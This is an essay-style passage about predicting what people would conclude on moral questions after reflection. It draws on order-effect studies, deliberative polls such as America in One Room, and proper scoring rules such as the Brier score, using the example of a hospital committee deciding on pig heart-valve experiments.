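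Carlsmith, in *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy* (2026), applies this thought to AI systems. They will often have to extend human concepts to situations that humans have never faced, and Carlsmith wants them to do it by "human-like philosophy", meaning the kind of philosophy humans would endorse on reflection. Carlsmith leaves open whether there is an objectively correct way to do this, particularly in ethics. If there isn't, teaching it to an AI may be more like bringing someone up in a culture than like teaching mathematics, where any rational being might end up with similar methods. Different people might also endorse different methods after reflecting, which raises the question "whose version of philosophy?", much like "aligned to whom?". Carlsmith leaves this open too, assuming only that the "who" is a human or a set of humans.

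A method of reflection can be a fact about the people who use it, so an AI system that knows a great deal about humans may be able to predict what conclusions they would reach with it, even if no other intelligent species would use the same method. But if the method is vague, the prediction will be vague too.

### What changes when philosophers see the cases in a different order

Experiments can test whether careful people give the same answer when an apparently irrelevant detail of R changes, though they can't test unlimited reflection. Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015), in *Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise, and Reflection*, tried this with 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy, nearly all doctorates, and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects. Each participant read two cases in which a runaway boxcar is about to kill five people. In one, somebody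 can save them by flipping a switch to send the boxcar towards one person instead. In the other, somebody can save them by putting a person in the boxcar's path, either by pushing a hiker off a footbridge or by dropping a person through a trapdoor. Participants rated each action from 1 (extremely good) to 7 (extremely bad).

Half of the participants, chosen at random, had to wait at least 15 seconds before answering each case. They were asked to use the time to consider arguments on both sides and imagine other versions of the case. Participants also saw the two cases in random order. On average, they rated flipping the switch 3.2 when it came first and 4.2 when it came second. Among those who read about the switch and the footbridge, 24% rated the two actions equally bad if they saw the switch first, and 45% did if they saw it second. Because the order was random, at least roughly a fifth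 of them would presumably have given a different answer about whether the actions were equivalent if they had read the cases in the opposite order.

Order affected the philosophers about as much as everyone else. Among professors specializing in ethics, 26% rated the two actions equally when the switch came first and 56% when it came second. This comparison included only 99 of them, however, and their apparent difference from other philosophers could be due to chance. Asking people to reflect made them less likely to rate the two actions equally, but Schwitzgebel and Cushman found no sign that it reduced the effect of order.

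Changing the wording of q had an even larger effect. Participants chose between a safe option and a gamble in problems like the one about a disease expected to kill 600 people. Philosophers chose the gamble 79% of the time when the options mentioned deaths and 32% when they mentioned people saved, so nearly half would have switched with the wording. For the other academics, the figures were 83% and 43%. People may hear "200 people will be saved" as "at least 200", which would make the switch rational. Schwitzgebel and Cushman doubt this explanation, partly because experts who know the problem should know that the numbers are exact.

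This result doesn't show that a month of reflection is equally fragile. Participants in the reflection group typically spent about a minute and a half on the first boxcar case, which most people would hesitate to call deep reflection. Order also had no detectable effect on whether philosophers accepted the general principle that using someone's death as a means is worse than causing it as a side effect, although an earlier study by the same researchers had found one. The researchers were surprised by their main result and still suspect that the most expert people with settled views are not so easily swayed, but they looked for such a group and didn't find it. Later work quoted in Daily Nous' *Philosophers, Concepts, and Cognitive Biases* (2022) likewise found philosophers no less susceptible than laypeople to a linguistic bias close to their own expertise.

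Not every question is this sensitive to order. *The (un)reliability of moral judgments*, a survey of studies of this kind, concludes that order has a real effect even allowing for some publication bias, but that it mostly changes judgments about marginal cases. No sequence of examples is likely to persuade many people that murder for fun is fine. This is less reassuring about moral advice than about morality in general, because people seldom ask for advice on such clear cases.

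### Two ways to think about the pigs

Carlsmith's example of a question that may have no single correct answer is whether it is morally acceptable to use pigs in medical experiments. Suppose a nurse sits on a hospital committee that must decide whether surgeons may test a new heart valve on pigs and then kill the animals. She begins with four beliefs.

1. It is acceptable to kill pigs to test a valve that will save patients.
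2. It would be wrong to do the same to a baby born with only weeks to live, however many patients it saved.
3. The more a creature can feel and understand, the more protection it deserves, whatever its species.
4. A pig can feel and understand at least as much as a newborn baby.

She can't keep all four beliefs, because if the baby deserves protection from the experiment, beliefs 3 and 4 imply that the pigs do too. The fourth belief is about facts, and we can suppose that the experts who brief her all confirm it.

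Under one procedure, R-cases, she spends two weeks working from particular cases to principles. She lists the cases she feels surest about and adjusts her general views to fit them. She is certain about the baby, and nearly as certain about the valve because one made from pig tissue keeps her father alive. So she gives up the third belief, decides that being human matters in itself, and votes for the experiment.

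Under the other, R-principles, she has the same two weeks, briefing and people to talk to, but she may keep a judgment about a case only if she can defend it with a principle she would accept everywhere else. She tries the principle that we may favour our own kind, but drops it when she notices what people have used it to justify doing to other humans. She can't find a better one, so she gives up the first belief and votes against the experiment, thinking uncomfortably about her father.

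Both procedures are defensible. R-cases protects her from accepting something monstrous because of a neat argument, and R-principles protects her from mistaking habit and family loyalty for insight. With either one, she makes no factual error, stands by her answer, and thinks she reached it properly. She could spend another two weeks comparing the methods, but she would then have to decide whether her certainty about the valve is a reason to doubt R-principles or the other way around.

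### What an adviser can do when procedures disagree

Suppose an AI system predicts a 90% chance that the nurse will approve the experiment after R-cases and a 10% chance that she will after R-principles. Both forecasts may be accurate, but they don't settle what the system should advise her.

The system could forecast over a distribution of procedures. It would give each procedure a weight w(R), with the weights adding up to 1, and combine its forecasts:

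P(approve) = Σ w(R) · P(J(i, q, R) = approve)

With equal weights the result is 50%, which is misleading on its own because it would be the same if the forecast were 50% under each procedure. The variance of a yes-or-no answer with probability *p* is *p*(1 − *p*), which is 0.25 here. Of that, 0.09 is uncertainty about what she will conclude once the procedure is known, and 0.16 is uncertainty about which procedure she will use. Learning more about how she thinks might reduce the 0.09, but the 0.16 will remain until somebody picks a procedure. The system should therefore report the separate forecasts as well as the average. It should also report where the weights came from, because researchers could look up how often people use each procedure, but weighting the procedures by how good they are is a moral judgment, even though it is expressed as a number.

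A more cautious system would give advice only where the procedures agree, for example where every procedure on a list gives the same answer at least 90% of the time. Carlsmith's 2021 essay offers some hope for this approach. Even if a person's possible idealized selves disagree about a lot, hardly any of them will want to torture cats or spend their lives eating bricks, so doing these things would be a mistake for that person. Yudkowsky's AI also doesn't guess when people's extrapolated wishes are too chaotic, and it needs much more agreement to push people towards something than to hold them back from it. For example, if our distant future selves would probably treasure cheesecake for reasons we can't understand, that is a decent reason not to destroy the cheesecake we have, but a poor reason to fill our lives with it.

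This is a good policy for a powerful AI system acting on its own. It is less helpful to a committee that has to vote on Thursday, because the committee must decide whether the surgeons get their pigs even if the system gives no advice. The advice also depends on who drew up the list of procedures. Adding a procedure can reduce but never increase the number of questions on which all of them agree, so anyone who wants to stop the system from advising on the pigs can add one that leads people to the opposite conclusion.

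The remaining option is to let the nurse choose the procedure. This respects her judgment and seems to suit an anti-realist, who thinks that the standards have to come from people. But which procedure to use is itself a question, q₁, on which she could reflect well or badly. Her considered answer, J(i, q₁, R₁), depends on the procedure R₁ that she uses to reflect on q₁. She could reflect on which R₁ to use, but she would need another procedure, R₂, to do that, and so on without end.

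She could stop the regress by using the procedure she prefers now. That would make her unreflective preference about methods the one judgment exempt from question, which is odd in a proposal that distrusts unreflective judgments. Or she could accept any procedure she would endorse after using it, but both of hers may meet that condition. After R-cases she is likely to favour R-cases because it let her keep her view of the valve, and after R-principles she is likely to favour R-principles because it rid her of what she now sees as a prejudice.

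Yudkowsky ran into the same problem. The AI was supposed to ask humanity how to extrapolate its wishes, but it could not ask without an extrapolation method that its programmers had already written. Yudkowsky hoped that most satisfactory starting methods would lead to the same outcome, but he was content with several outcomes as long as each would be nice to live in. Carlsmith argues instead in the 2021 essay that at some point a person has to stop trying to find out what an idealized self would choose and make the choice. On this view, the nurse is partly deciding what kind of person to be, rather than failing to discover the right procedure.

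None of this prevents anyone from scoring forecasts. If the committee announces R-cases in advance, J(i, q, R-cases) is a definite thing to predict. The regress only undermines the further claim that this judgment approximates what the nurse would conclude under ideal conditions. But good forecasts make the choice of procedure more awkward. Once the system has told her which answer each method will probably lead her to, she can hardly choose a method without also choosing an answer about the pigs. She could commit to a method before looking at the forecasts, but whether she ought to do that is another question about procedure.

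## How reflection can be run to produce the answers

The best-tested way to have groups reflect is the deliberative poll, which is meant to show what people would think if they knew more and had thought harder. The political scientist James Fishkin devised it, and researchers have run such polls since 1994. Fishkin owns the trademark and has co-written much of the research, so a good deal of the evidence comes from people who believe in the method.

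### A deliberative poll, step by step

Suppose a health ministry wants to know whether the public would accept, on reflection, killing pigs to test heart valves. It starts by drawing a random sample, so that the people who reflect resemble the public as a whole. But people can decline to take part. *Disaggregating Deliberation's Effects* (Farrar, Fishkin and colleagues) describes a 2002 poll around New Haven, Connecticut, in which 1,032 people answered the first survey and 133 attended the weekend of deliberation. Those who attended were somewhat more educated than those who stayed away, and more likely to live in New Haven itself. A poll about pigs might underrepresent farmers, who can't easily leave their animals for a weekend.

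Everyone in the sample answers a survey before seeing any materials. This survey is needed to tell what the reflection changed, and it also supplies the no-change forecast, which predicts that people will end up where they began. But some respondents will make up an opinion about heart valves on the spot, and their first considered opinion will then be recorded as a change of mind.

Participants then receive a briefing with the strongest arguments for and against each option, which a committee of people who disagree with each other must approve. Sandefur, Birdsall and colleagues (2020), in *Deliberative Democracy and the Resource Curse*, ran a national deliberative poll in Tanzania on what to do with newly discovered natural gas. Researchers, industry representatives, civil society leaders and politicians from all three major parties approved the script of its half-hour video. Committee approval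 protects participants from a one-sided briefing only if a member notices the slant. For example, surgeons and animal-welfare charities might agree on a text that never mentions the view that nobody should breed pigs at all.

Participants then discuss the options in small groups, usually of ten to fifteen. The organizers assign people at random, so that they meet others they would never normally talk to, and train the moderators to keep their views to themselves. The danger is that a few confident people dominate. Sandefur and colleagues cite an earlier study of discussions about oil money in São Tomé and Príncipe, in which group leaders largely determined the results. In Tanzania they assigned both participants and facilitators to groups at random, which let them test for such influence. Opinions did not move towards those of the facilitator, the men, any identifiable social class or the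 group's initial majority. There were only 25 groups at a time, so they could have missed a modest influence.

Each group also agrees on questions for a panel of experts who disagree with one another, so people can ask about what puzzles them. A cardiologist and a vet could tell the groups how many patients the valve might save and how much the pigs would suffer. But somebody will eventually ask whether a pig's death matters as much as a baby's, and choosing panelists for that question brings back the problem of who counts as a moral expert. The ministry could seat a philosopher from each side, but the groups might side with the one they like more.

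At the end, participants fill in the first questionnaire again in confidence, so someone who has gone along with the group for two days can still disagree privately. They don't vote or write a joint statement. Luskin, Sood and colleagues (2022) note in *Deliberative Distortions?* that having to make a collective decision may change how discussion affects people. One limitation is that participants answer the survey before they return to their usual friends and newspapers, and their answers may change once they do.

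A control group answers both surveys without the briefing or the discussions. If a famous valve patient is in the news that week, the control group's answers should change too, and the ministry will not attribute that change to the poll. A control group can show that the event changed people's minds, but not which part of it did.

### America in One Room

In September 2019, 523 registered voters from across the United States spent a long weekend in Dallas discussing 47 policy proposals at an event called America in One Room. They rated each proposal from 0 to 10 before and after, as did a control group of 844. The two parties began far apart on 26 of the proposals, with at least 15% of one party's supporters at one end of the scale, at least 15% of the other's at the opposite end, and most of the rest leaning toward their own party's end.

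Fishkin, Bolotnyy and colleagues (2024), in *Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects?*, report that the parties' average positions moved significantly closer on 20 of the 26 proposals. Some changes were very large. The share of Republicans who wanted to force undocumented immigrants to return home before applying to come back legally fell from 79% before the weekend to 40% after it. Among Democrats, support for giving every newborn a government bond fell from 62% to 21%. The control group hardly changed, so a no-change forecast would have been far more accurate for them than for the people who went to Dallas.

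The parties did not always move towards each other. Republican support for admitting fewer refugees fell from 65% to 34%, but Democratic opposition also grew, from 58% to 75%. On average, participants moved to the left in four of the five policy areas and to the right on the economy, which makes a simple partisan slant in the materials less likely. A subtler slant is still possible, because participants became warmer towards trade and refugees and more doubtful about expensive new programmes, which is roughly what many policy experts already thought. The Tanzanian participants also moved towards economic orthodoxy on several questions, though they still strongly preferred spending the gas money to saving it. The experts may be right, and people may see this once they hear the arguments, or people may end up agreeing with experts because experts helped to write the briefing.

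Fishkin and colleagues asked the policy questions again ten months later, in July 2020. They combined the 26 divisive proposals into a single score from most liberal to most conservative, and participants' scores had moved much of the way back to where they started. Compared with the control group, the effect on policy views seems to have disappeared. Fishkin and colleagues argue that this does not matter much for a public consultation. Memories fade and people return to their old networks, they say, but a government that consults the public wants to know what people think while the arguments are fresh.

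That is a reasonable answer for a government, but it works less well for moral advice, which has to match judgments that people continue to hold. A forecaster could have predicted every September answer and still been wrong about what the same people thought the following July. It is unclear which answers were better. People may have forgotten the arguments by July, which would make their September answers better informed, or a friendly group may have swayed them in September, which would make their July answers more their own. Researchers could find out by showing participants their September answers and the arguments again, and asking which answer they now accept.

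The weekend does seem to have had some lasting effect. In October 2020, a year after Dallas, Joe Biden led Donald Trump in voting intentions by 3.8 percentage points in the control group and by 28.2 points among participants. Fishkin and colleagues attribute this to a civic awakening, since participants also followed the campaign more closely and knew more about politics. But by their own estimate, the change in policy views over the weekend raised the probability of voting for Biden by only about 2 percentage points. Widening his lead by 24 points takes roughly 12 points of extra support, so most of the difference must have another cause.

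### Who ends up agreeing with whom

An average can stay the same even when nearly everyone's answer changes. If half of the supporters of a pig experiment become opponents and an equal number of opponents become supporters, the average will not change, but a forecaster who had predicted each person's answer would have got many of them wrong.

Goyal, Gelauff and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Polarization*, measure this kind of movement, which they call opinion mixing. They take every pair of participants and check whether the person who was more favourable to a proposal before deliberation is still the more favourable one afterwards. If *C* pairs keep their order and *D* pairs reverse it, the measure, known as Kendall's rank correlation, is

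τ = (*C* − *D*) / (*C* + *D*)

It equals 1 if everyone keeps their place in the order, even if the whole group has moved a long way, and about 0 if the final order is unrelated to the first. The data come from two large online polls for the technology company Meta. The 2022 poll, on bullying and harassment in virtual spaces, had 6,342 participants in 32 countries, and the 2023 poll, on generative AI, had 1,529 participants.

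In the 2022 poll, the median τ across 71 questions was 0.248 for participants and 0.296 for the control group, and participants had the lower τ on 69 of the questions. The 2023 poll showed the same pattern, with medians of 0.327 and 0.385. Goyal and colleagues take this as a sign that deliberation leads people to reconsider their views instead of drifting together.

The result is consistent but smaller than it sounds. The share of pairs that keep their order is (1 + τ)/2, about 62% for the 2022 participants and 65% for the controls. More than a third of the pairs in the control group therefore swapped places without any briefing or requested discussion, presumably in large part because people's answers vary on repetition. Deliberation added only two or three percentage points. Careless answers from tired participants would also lower τ, so good reasoning may not have caused the extra movement.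 With this much movement, it would be hard to forecast one person's considered judgment from her first answer and the average change.

Discussion also did not reliably reduce disagreement. In 2022, disagreement among participants grew on 28 of the 71 questions, while among controls, who only answered the same survey twice, it shrank slightly on 69. In 2023, disagreement among participants grew on only 4 of 44 questions. The second poll gives some support to the hope that better reflection will make people's moral judgments converge, but the first gives little.

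Goyal and colleagues also studied what people said in a 2021 poll of 617 participants, which they ran with 38 American colleges and universities. They had an AI model rate 6,232 statements from 116 small groups on a three-point scale from opposed to supportive. When a group's statements about a proposal were one point more favourable, the group's average opinion of it rose by an extra 1.6 points out of 10. Even people who had said nothing about that proposal moved, by about 1.2 points. The link was stronger when speakers gave more justification, but new ideas made no detectable difference.

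The researchers present this as good news for reason-giving, but the justification score measures whether a statement "includes examples or anecdotes to support the speaker's point", so a touching story would score well. The study also had no control group, and the briefing may have changed people's minds before they spoke. If the discussion itself had even part of this effect, a participant's answer depends on which room she is assigned to, and a forecast made before the assignment has to allow for that.

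### Is it the briefing or the talking?

Flying hundreds of people to a hotel is expensive, so it would be useful to know whether mailing them the briefing would be enough. Farrar and colleagues tested this in the New Haven poll, which covered the future of the regional airport and whether towns should share some of their tax revenue. Half of the small groups discussed the airport first and the other half revenue-sharing first, and the researchers surveyed everyone between the two discussions. All participants had already received the same briefing, so any difference between the halves at that point should come from the discussions and expert panels.

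On a scale from −1 to 1, people who had just discussed revenue-sharing moved 0.31 towards voluntary or state-encouraged sharing and away from purely local control. Those who had spent the morning discussing the airport had not moved at all, but they shifted by a similar amount after they discussed revenue-sharing. On the airport, people who had discussed it moved 0.17 and the others 0.09, a gap that could easily be chance.

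Farrar and colleagues suspect that people had already made up their minds about the airport. The main local newspaper had run 74 articles on airport expansion in the previous year and 7 on revenue-sharing. *Disaggregating the Effects of Deliberation on Policy Attitudes in the United States*, a summary of the study by the research network J-PAL, reports that other deliberative polls have also found larger changes on less prominent issues.

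The Tanzanian experiment isolated the effect of the briefing more directly. Of 2,001 people in the first survey, 702 watched the video, and the researchers invited 401 of these to two days of discussion and expert panels in Dar es Salaam. The video alone taught people something about the gas but had no detectable effect on any policy view. People who were also invited to the event became more favourable to selling gas abroad, by about 0.27 standard deviations, and less favourable to handing out the revenue in cash, by about 0.29. Interviewers recorded these answers by phone weeks later, so the changes lasted at least that long.

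Sandefur and colleagues conclude that deliberation itself, not information, changed people's minds. But those invited to the two days of deliberation also learned more about the gas. Their quiz scores rose by 0.33 standard deviations, compared with 0.13 for those who only saw the video. People may learn more when an expert answers a question they have just thought of than when they hear the same answer in a video.

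In an Australian citizens' jury on an environmental issue, however, jurors' attitudes changed more while they were taking in information than during the formal discussion (Goodin and Niemeyer, *When Does Deliberation Begin?*). Goodin and Niemeyer call the thinking people do in that phase "deliberation within". The jury was small, and its members knew they would have to discuss what they heard, so they may have listened more carefully than people watching a video in a Tanzanian village. Together, these studies suggest that a briefing can be enough if people put effort into it, and that expecting to discuss it with strangers is one way to get them to do so.

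### From policy to moral questions

These polls all asked about policy, as did South Korea's 2017 poll on whether to finish two nuclear reactors at Shin-Kori. Someone who rates a policy weighs facts and values together. Democrats in Dallas who turned against bonds for newborns worried about the national debt, so many of them may have changed their minds about what the country could afford rather than what it owes to children. People can also think something is wrong without wanting a law against it. A vegetarian who believes eating meat is immoral might still rate a ban on meat at 0.

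Policy polls are therefore good evidence that ordinary people can complete a demanding procedure and change their answers, but weak evidence about how much their moral judgments would change. The ministry can ask participants directly whether it would be wrong to kill the pigs. It should also ask how much they think pigs suffer and how many patients they expect the valve to save. If people change their moral answer but not these factual ones, something other than new facts has changed their minds.

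Many moral questions also resemble the airport more than revenue-sharing, since most adults have been hearing about them for years. Farrar and colleagues point out that when people barely change their views on a familiar issue, they may already be close to what they would think with full information, or they may be far from it. The difference matters a great deal to someone forecasting moral judgments, but a survey can't show which is true.

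Some psychologists doubt that reasons change moral judgments much. In *Reasons Probably Won't Change Your Mind* (2018), Stanley and colleagues had people choose between two options in a moral dilemma, read reasons for one or both options, and choose again. People who read only opposing reasons switched more often than those who read only supporting ones, but the effect was small, and most people kept their first answer regardless of which reasons they read. Participants also rated the reasons for their own choice as better than the reasons against it.

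Paxton, Ungar and Greene (2012), in *Reflection and Reasoning in Moral Judgment*, found that extra time to think can change how people respond to a moral argument. Their participants judged a case of consensual sex between an adult brother and sister, which people tend to condemn even when they can't say why. Each participant read either a strong or a weak argument defending the pair. The strong argument was more persuasive, but only among people who had extra time to think before answering.

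A classroom experiment came closer to what the ministry would need. Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer (2020), in *Do Ethics Classes Influence Student Behavior?*, assigned 1,332 students to read a philosophy article and spend 50 minutes discussing it. The article was about the ethics of either eating meat or giving to charity. Afterwards, 43% of the meat group agreed that eating factory-farmed meat is unethical, compared with 29% of the charity group. The share of larger campus food purchases that contained meat fell from 52% to 45% in the meat group and stayed at 52% in the charity group. Students may have answered the questionnaire to please their teachers, but they had little reason to choose their food for that purpose.

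So moral judgments do change, though far less readily than the answers that changed most in Dallas. When they don't, a forecast of no change is hard to beat, and an adviser who claims to know what you would think on reflection may only be reporting your current view.

### Reflecting alone

A person can also reflect alone. Suppose the nurse on the hospital committee agrees to follow a set procedure. On the first day she writes down whether she thinks the pig experiment is acceptable, why, and how sure she is. She reads the briefing, then works through pairs of cases that differ in one respect, such as a pig and a dog, or a heart valve and a face cream. For each pair she says whether the difference matters and what principle would explain her answer. When a principle conflicts with her judgment about a case, she has to choose which to give up.

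She then reads the best case against her view, written by somebody who believes it, and revises her summary of it until a supporter accepts it as fair. After waiting two weeks, she answers the original question again. A month later, the researchers send her that answer and her reasons and ask whether she still stands by them. Deliberative polls don't normally include this last step, although it comes closest to what reflective endorsement means.

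Esterling, Neblo and Jewell (2025) compared group discussion with a simpler form of individual reflection. Two sitting US senators helped them recruit several hundred constituents to consider immigration reform. They randomly assigned people to discuss it online, deliberate individually or only receive information. Discussion had more benefits on several measures. This fits the view that people are "poor monadic reasoners but not poor group reasoners", a phrase Niemeyer quotes with approval in *How Deliberation Happens*. Two decades earlier, however, Niemeyer had helped show how much of their deliberation the Australian jurors did in their own heads.

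Reflecting alone is cheaper than deliberating in a group. The New Haven organizers paid each participant $200 on top of the cost of moderators and panels, and the Dallas event also had to bring people from all over the country. Online polls have narrowed the difference in cost. On one platform, an automated moderator gives each speaker 45 seconds at a time, and a single event has involved up to 1,000 people in 104 groups. But the nurse's version takes more than six weeks, and the people who finish it may be those who enjoy thinking about ethics.

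When the nurse reflects alone in her kitchen, nobody will make her feel foolish for changing her mind or for refusing to. But nobody will notice if she dismisses a good argument, and Stanley and colleagues' results suggest that she will. She also depends completely on the written materials. In a group, a farmer might mention something about pigs that the briefing committee never thought of, or might confidently say something false. Researchers who want to know exactly what procedure produced a judgment will prefer to have people reflect alone, because then they know what everyone read, whereas each small group hears something different.

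It is harder to say which method comes closer to the ideal, because an anti-realist first has to decide which ideal makes a judgment correct. *Deliberative Distortions?* treats deliberation as a matter of degree. The unattainable top of the scale is something like the philosopher Jürgen Habermas's ideal speech situation, in which people make, answer and weigh every argument, free of coercion. Most everyday conversation is near the bottom, and a deliberative poll moves people up. But full-information theorists idealize a single person rather than a conversation, and the weeks alone may bring people closer to that ideal than a poll does.

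### Checking whether the answers settle

Researchers can check whether a procedure's answers depend on things that shouldn't matter, even if they can't observe the ideal target. The ministry could have two committees write separate briefings and randomly assign each participant to read one. If approval of the pig experiment is 60% with one briefing and 40% with the other, then "what the public thinks on reflection" depends partly on who wrote the briefing.

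Such a test needs many people. With 250 participants per briefing and opinion split about evenly, the two results could differ by almost 9 percentage points through chance alone. Reducing that to 3 points would take more than 2,100 people per briefing, several times the size of America in One Room. Such numbers are more realistic if people reflect individually. The New Haven design also helps, because participants can all eventually read both briefings, in different orders and with a survey in between, so nobody is left with only one version.

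The ministry could also survey participants after a weekend, after a month of further reading and discussion, and again after six months, to see whether their views change less each time. It should look at individuals as well as averages, because individuals can keep changing their opinions after the average has stopped moving. It would also need a control group that answers the same number of surveys, since the Meta polls suggest that people's views draw slightly closer together just from being asked twice.

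Answers can stop changing without being close to the ideal target. People may be bored, or embarrassed to drop a position they have long defended in front of others. Checking whether answers have stopped changing is therefore more informative when combined with checking whether groups that began with different briefings agree. If they reach the same answer after six months of hearing everything, the choice of briefing mattered only at the start. If each group settles on its own answer and keeps it after reading the other group's briefing, more time is unlikely to produce agreement, and anyone forecasting what the public would endorse has to specify which briefing they assume.

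## Scoring a moral forecast

Suppose a health ministry wants to test an AI system meant to forecast what the public would think, on reflection, about killing pigs to test heart valves. The ministry first has to settle the question, the participants and the procedure, including which day's answer counts as final and how to treat people who leave early. If it settles any of this after seeing the answers, it can probably find some version of the test on which the system did well.

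The system then makes its forecast, and the ministry seals it. The ministry could leave the file with a third party, or publish a cryptographic fingerprint that would no longer match if anyone changed a number. Participants and moderators shouldn't see the forecast, in case it affects the answers. The ministry should also record what information the system had. Forecasting is much easier after seeing the first survey, and only a system that has seen it can be fairly compared with the no-change forecast, which repeats that survey's results.

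Next the ministry runs the reflection. Finally it scores every forecast, including the embarrassing ones, with a formula that everyone accepted beforehand.

### Formulas that reward honesty

The best-known scoring formula is the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for weather forecasts. For a yes-or-no question, it is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 for yes and 0 for no. Lower scores are better. A system that gives a 70% probability that the nurse on the hospital committee will approve of the pig experiment scores 0.09 if she approves and 0.49 if she doesn't.

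The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, which means that a forecaster gets the best expected score by stating its true probabilities. If the forecaster believes the probability is *p* but states *r*, its expected score is

*p*(1 − *r*)² + (1 − *p*)*r*² = (*r* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*)

The last term doesn't depend on what the forecaster states, and the term before it is zero only when *r* equals *p*. Under some sensible-looking formulas, stating one's true belief doesn't minimize the expected loss. If the ministry used the absolute difference between the probability and the outcome, a forecaster who believed 70% would expect to lose 0.42 by stating 70% but only 0.30, the lowest possible, by stating 100%.

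The logarithmic score is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to the answer that came up. The expected score is −*p* ln *r* − (1 − *p*) ln(1 − *r*), which is also lowest when *r* equals *p*, so this rule is proper too. It differs from the Brier score mainly in penalizing confident mistakes more heavily. A forecaster who gives approval a 99% probability and is wrong scores 0.98 under the Brier rule, where the worst possible score is 1, and 4.6 under the logarithmic rule. At 99.9% the Brier score hardly changes, but the logarithmic score rises to 6.9, and at 100% it is infinite. This discourages false certainty, but the Brier score seems safer for moral judgments because people sometimes tick the wrong box, and under the logarithmic rule a single slip could ruin a forecaster's otherwise excellent record.

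Neither formula guarantees honesty in every contest. If the ministry hires only the top scorer, a forecaster in a crowded field may do better by exaggerating and hoping to get lucky. The incentive to be honest also depends on forecasters having no influence over the answers, and an adviser often has some.

### A share, a distribution or one person's answer

The ministry mainly needs to know what share of the public would accept the experiment. Say that 48% of its 400 participants accept it before the poll and 60% afterwards. The ministry can score forecasts of the share by their squared error, and compare each with the no-change forecast using a measure called skill:

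skill = 1 − (forecaster's squared error ÷ baseline's squared error)

A perfect forecast has a skill of 1, and a forecast no better than the baseline has a skill of 0.

| Forecast | Squared error | Skill against no change |
|---|---|---|
| 58% | 0.0004 | 0.97 |
| 48% (no change) | 0.0144 | 0 |
| 75% | 0.0225 | −0.56 |

The forecaster who said 75% correctly predicted a large rise in support, but the ministry would have been closer to the actual figure by assuming that nobody would change their mind.

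Skill on a single question can be misleading. If support had ended at 49%, the no-change forecast would have had a squared error of only 0.0001, and a forecast of 51%, just two points off, would have had a skill of −3. It is better to average the squared errors over many questions before dividing. The questions should come from several polls, since all the answers in one poll depend on the same people and much the same briefing.

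Chance also limits how finely the ministry can rank good forecasters. With 400 participants and support at 60%, the sampling error is √(0.6 × 0.4 ÷ 400), or about 2.4 percentage points. Even a forecaster who knew exactly what level of support the whole population would reach would have an expected squared error of 0.0006, higher than the 58% forecaster's actual result. If the true share is 60%, a forecast of 61% is better than one of 58%, but the 58% forecast would score better in about 42% of polls this size. Reducing the sampling error to 1 point would take 2,400 participants, or more if people in the same discussion group influence each other.

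A single share or average can also hide how opinions are spread. If participants rate the experiment from 0 to 10, an average of 5 might mean that nearly everyone is lukewarm or that half are delighted and half appalled. A forecaster can instead predict the full distribution by stating what share of people will give each rating. A suitable score compares the predicted and actual shares at or below each point on the scale, squares the differences and adds them up. If someone answers 7, this score penalizes a prediction of 6 less than a prediction of 0. The distribution describes how people will differ from each other. The forecaster can state its own uncertainty separately, for example by predicting 58% support and saying it is 90% sure the figure will fall between 50% and 66%.

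The daughter deciding about her mother's care home needs a forecast of one person's answer, and a well-calibrated forecaster can be nearly useless for that. Suppose 60% of people in her position end up endorsing the move. A system that gives every one of them a forecast of 60% is perfectly calibrated, and its average Brier score is 0.24. Another system might give half of them a forecast of 90% and the other half 30%. If those forecasts match the share of each half that endorses the move, this system is just as well calibrated, but it has a better average score of 0.15.

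Bet On It's *Extending the Enlightened Preference Approach*, a blog post on estimating what people would want if they knew more, explains why this matters more for some decisions than others. Everyone has to live with the same policy, so a government only needs to know how knowledge would change the overall distribution of opinion. But purchases are individual, and even if the average consumer would choose differently with more knowledge, many might not, and some might change in the opposite direction. The error term in a statistical estimate may just be what a particular person wants. Moving one's mother is more like a purchase than a policy in this respect.

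### How often people agree with themselves

Nobody can reliably predict the nurse's answer if she would have answered differently on another day. In *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2022) asked 288 people to judge six dilemmas about sacrificing one person to save others, twice, about a week apart. Participants changed 49% of their ratings on a seven-point scale. In 14% of cases they crossed the midpoint, reversing their judgment about whether the person should act. These reversals ranged from 8% for a surgeon who could kill a patient for his organs to 20% for diverting poisonous gas from five workers to one.

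Some of these people might have thought about the dilemmas during the week and changed their minds for good reasons, but only about a sixth of the changed ratings came from people who reported changing their minds after further thought or discussion. People who changed an answer in the second week were also more likely than others to change again in the third.

*On the Stability of Moral Judgment Over Time* (Rehren, 2020) also analysed data from 127 people who had rated general moral statements. Depending on the topic, 13–20% of their answers switched sides over two and a half years, and 10–15% did over the following year. If people were steadily revising their moral views, far more answers should switch over two and a half years than over a week. The rates for these two periods are quite close, which suggests that much of the switching is noise, although the questions and the people were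 different.

People answer moral questions much more consistently when the questions are easy. In one of the two experiments in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues, 2024), participants repeatedly chose which of two fictional patients should get a kidney, in up to ten sessions over two weeks. The 52 people analysed gave their usual answer about 99% of the time in cases where nearly everyone chose the same patient, but only 86–88% of the time in cases that divided participants. Only five of the 52 gave the same answer every time to every repeated case. On the divisive cases, people also took longer when they departed from their usual answer, so haste probably doesn't explain the inconsistency. People mostly want advice about cases that feel close, which are the ones they answer least consistently.

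This inconsistency sets a noise ceiling, the highest accuracy any forecaster can reach. If people give their usual answer 85% of the time, a forecaster who knew everyone's usual answer would be right 85% of the time. An AI system that is right 68% of the time has reached 80% of that ceiling (68 ÷ 85).

Dividing the system's 68% accuracy by the 85% ceiling gives 0.80, but this overstates its skill because it includes lucky guesses. If 60% of the answers are "approve", a forecaster who always predicts approval scores 0.71 without knowing anything about the people involved. A fairer score is the fraction of the gap between that baseline and the ceiling that the system has closed, which is (68 − 60) ÷ (85 − 60), or 0.32.

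The ceiling also depends on what "agreeing with oneself" means. Researchers often ask a question only twice and report how often the two answers match. If they match 85% of the time, the ceiling may be higher than 85%, because either answer could differ from the one the person usually gives. The ceiling is about 92% if everyone is equally consistent, but 85% if seven people in ten always give the same answer and the other three choose at random between two options. Two answers per person aren't enough to show where in this range the true ceiling lies.

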